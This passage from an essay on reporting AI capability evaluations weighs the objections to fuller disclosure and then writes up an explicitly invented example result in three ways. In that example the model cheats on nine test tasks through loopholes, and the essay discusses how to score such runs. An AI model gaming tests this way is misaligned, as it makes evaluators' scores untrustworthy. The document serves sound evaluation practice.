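Only one party had published a score for 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, so few results have independent confirmation. In about half of the groups where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5%. Some of those differences might reflect reasonable ranges and others different protocols, but a reader has no good way to tell which without knowing the settings.

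### The case against fuller disclosure

AI companies often write model reports quickly, on commercial schedules, and filling in a long form takes time away from testing. Reuel and colleagues argue that checklists demand a lot of mental effort, duplicate work across teams and have historically had little uptake. They propose filling in as much as possible automatically from existing sources, though software can extract only what somebody has published.

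Writing down a setting takes little space. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, whose three core items are the exact model version, the capability the paper claims to assess, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting these three would take about 500 characters, or two sentences, in most papers. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own standard and found that many criteria needed only a few sentences.

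Running more tests is much more expensive than disclosing which ones were run. The International Network acknowledges that outside evaluators have limited resources, and it leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice and which steps to prioritise. Evaluators can disclose what they tested without settling either question. Under STREAM, an evaluator who tested no alternative conditions can earn half a point by saying so and the full point by explaining why. The sentence "The evaluator tested only one token budget" requires no extra testing and warns the reader that the score could be far too low.

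Security is a stronger objection to publishing full details, because a description of how evaluators bypassed a model's safeguards, or a sample question about a dangerous pathogen, could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to leave such details out of the public report and share them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then confirms in the report what it has seen. Developers can also publish a test question with the dangerous parts blacked out, as long as readers can still see how hard the question is.

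This is a reasonable compromise, but readers must trust the independent body's competence and independence, as they had to with METR's assessment of Anthropic. The objection also applies to less of the report than it might seem to. To interpret a score, readers mostly need the token limit, the number of attempts, the treatment of cheating and the width of the interval, which would rarely help anyone build a weapon. Details of a scaffold or a fine-tuning method are harder to publish because they may be commercially valuable as well as dangerous.

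Some readers, such as a minister or a purchasing manager, want one number and may have no use for a page of settings. A report that buries its conclusion under those settings fails these readers. Evaluation Cards addresses this by presenting the same record in two ways, one for researchers and one for people who work on policy. NIST (2026) has asked procurement specialists and business decision-makers, as well as people who run evaluations, to comment on its latest draft, which should help show what these readers use.

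A single number can be enough if the sentence containing it makes clear whether it is a lower bound ("at least 35%") or an estimate ("about 41%"). The two support different decisions, so the evaluator has to know which decision the reader faces before choosing between them.

Disclosure can also create false confidence, since a long and orderly report looks rigorous. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can satisfy their standard even if the evaluation behind it is badly flawed, and they warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. A full report still gives outsiders a chance to find the flaws.

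### The invented example written up three ways

Suppose that in the example, protocol A allowed 1 million tokens per task, and protocols B and C each allowed 10 million. These budgets and all the other figures in the three statements below are invented.

As a lower bound, the result could read:

> An attacker who can run protocol B (a simple scaffold, 10 million tokens and one attempt per task) could solve at least 35% of tasks of this kind. The model solved 46 of 100 tasks, with cheating runs counted as failures. The 35% figure is the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit after correcting for picking the best of three protocols. Fine-tuning, a larger budget or a better scaffold would probably raise it. Leaked solutions or undetected cheating would mean it is too high.

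This version is for someone who has to prepare for misuse, such as a security team or an official deciding whether safeguards are already overdue. It gives them a level of capability they can safely assume an attacker has. Someone considering a release without safeguards can't take it as evidence of safety, because it doesn't establish how far above 35% a better-equipped attacker could get.

As a bracketed range, the evaluator could write up protocol C:

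> If the model had been unable to cheat, it would have solved 41% to 50% of the test tasks under protocol C (a specialised scaffold, with 10 million tokens and one attempt per task). The low end counts all nine cheating runs as failures, and the high end counts them all as successes. Sampling error widens the range to 33–58% for similar tasks, at the 95% level. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the nine tasks would narrow the range.

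A regulator or an outside reviewer can use this version to check whether a disputed scoring rule affects the decision. Both ends of the 41–50% range are below the 55% threshold, so the score on these 100 tasks stays below it however the evaluator treats cheating. The wider interval extends past 55%, so more tasks would be useful even after the evaluator has dealt with the cheating.

The combined estimate adds the second team's repeat of protocol B:

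> Under protocol B (a simple scaffold, with 10 million tokens and one attempt per task), the model solves about 41% of tasks of this kind, with a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 46%. The estimate pools two results, 46 successes in 100 tasks and 160 in 400, and the difference between them is small enough to be due to chance. Runs in which the model cheated count as failures. More tasks would narrow the interval, and a different scaffold or budget would give a different rate.

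This serves a researcher comparing models under fixed conditions, or a company that plans to use the model in a similar way. Both want the most accurate figure for one protocol and have no reason to prefer erring high or low. The pooled estimate may be slightly high because the first evaluator chose B for its high score, but that result makes up only a fifth of the pooled tasks, so the bias probably adds less than a point. A cautious evaluator could report only the second team's 40%, with an interval of 35% to 45%.

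A committee deciding on a release might see "about 41%, with an interval of 37% to 46%" and conclude that the model is safely below 55%, although the interval doesn't account for the elicitation gap. For that committee, the evaluator should put the lower bound first, followed by an estimate of how much the score could rise with better elicitation and the evidence for that estimate.
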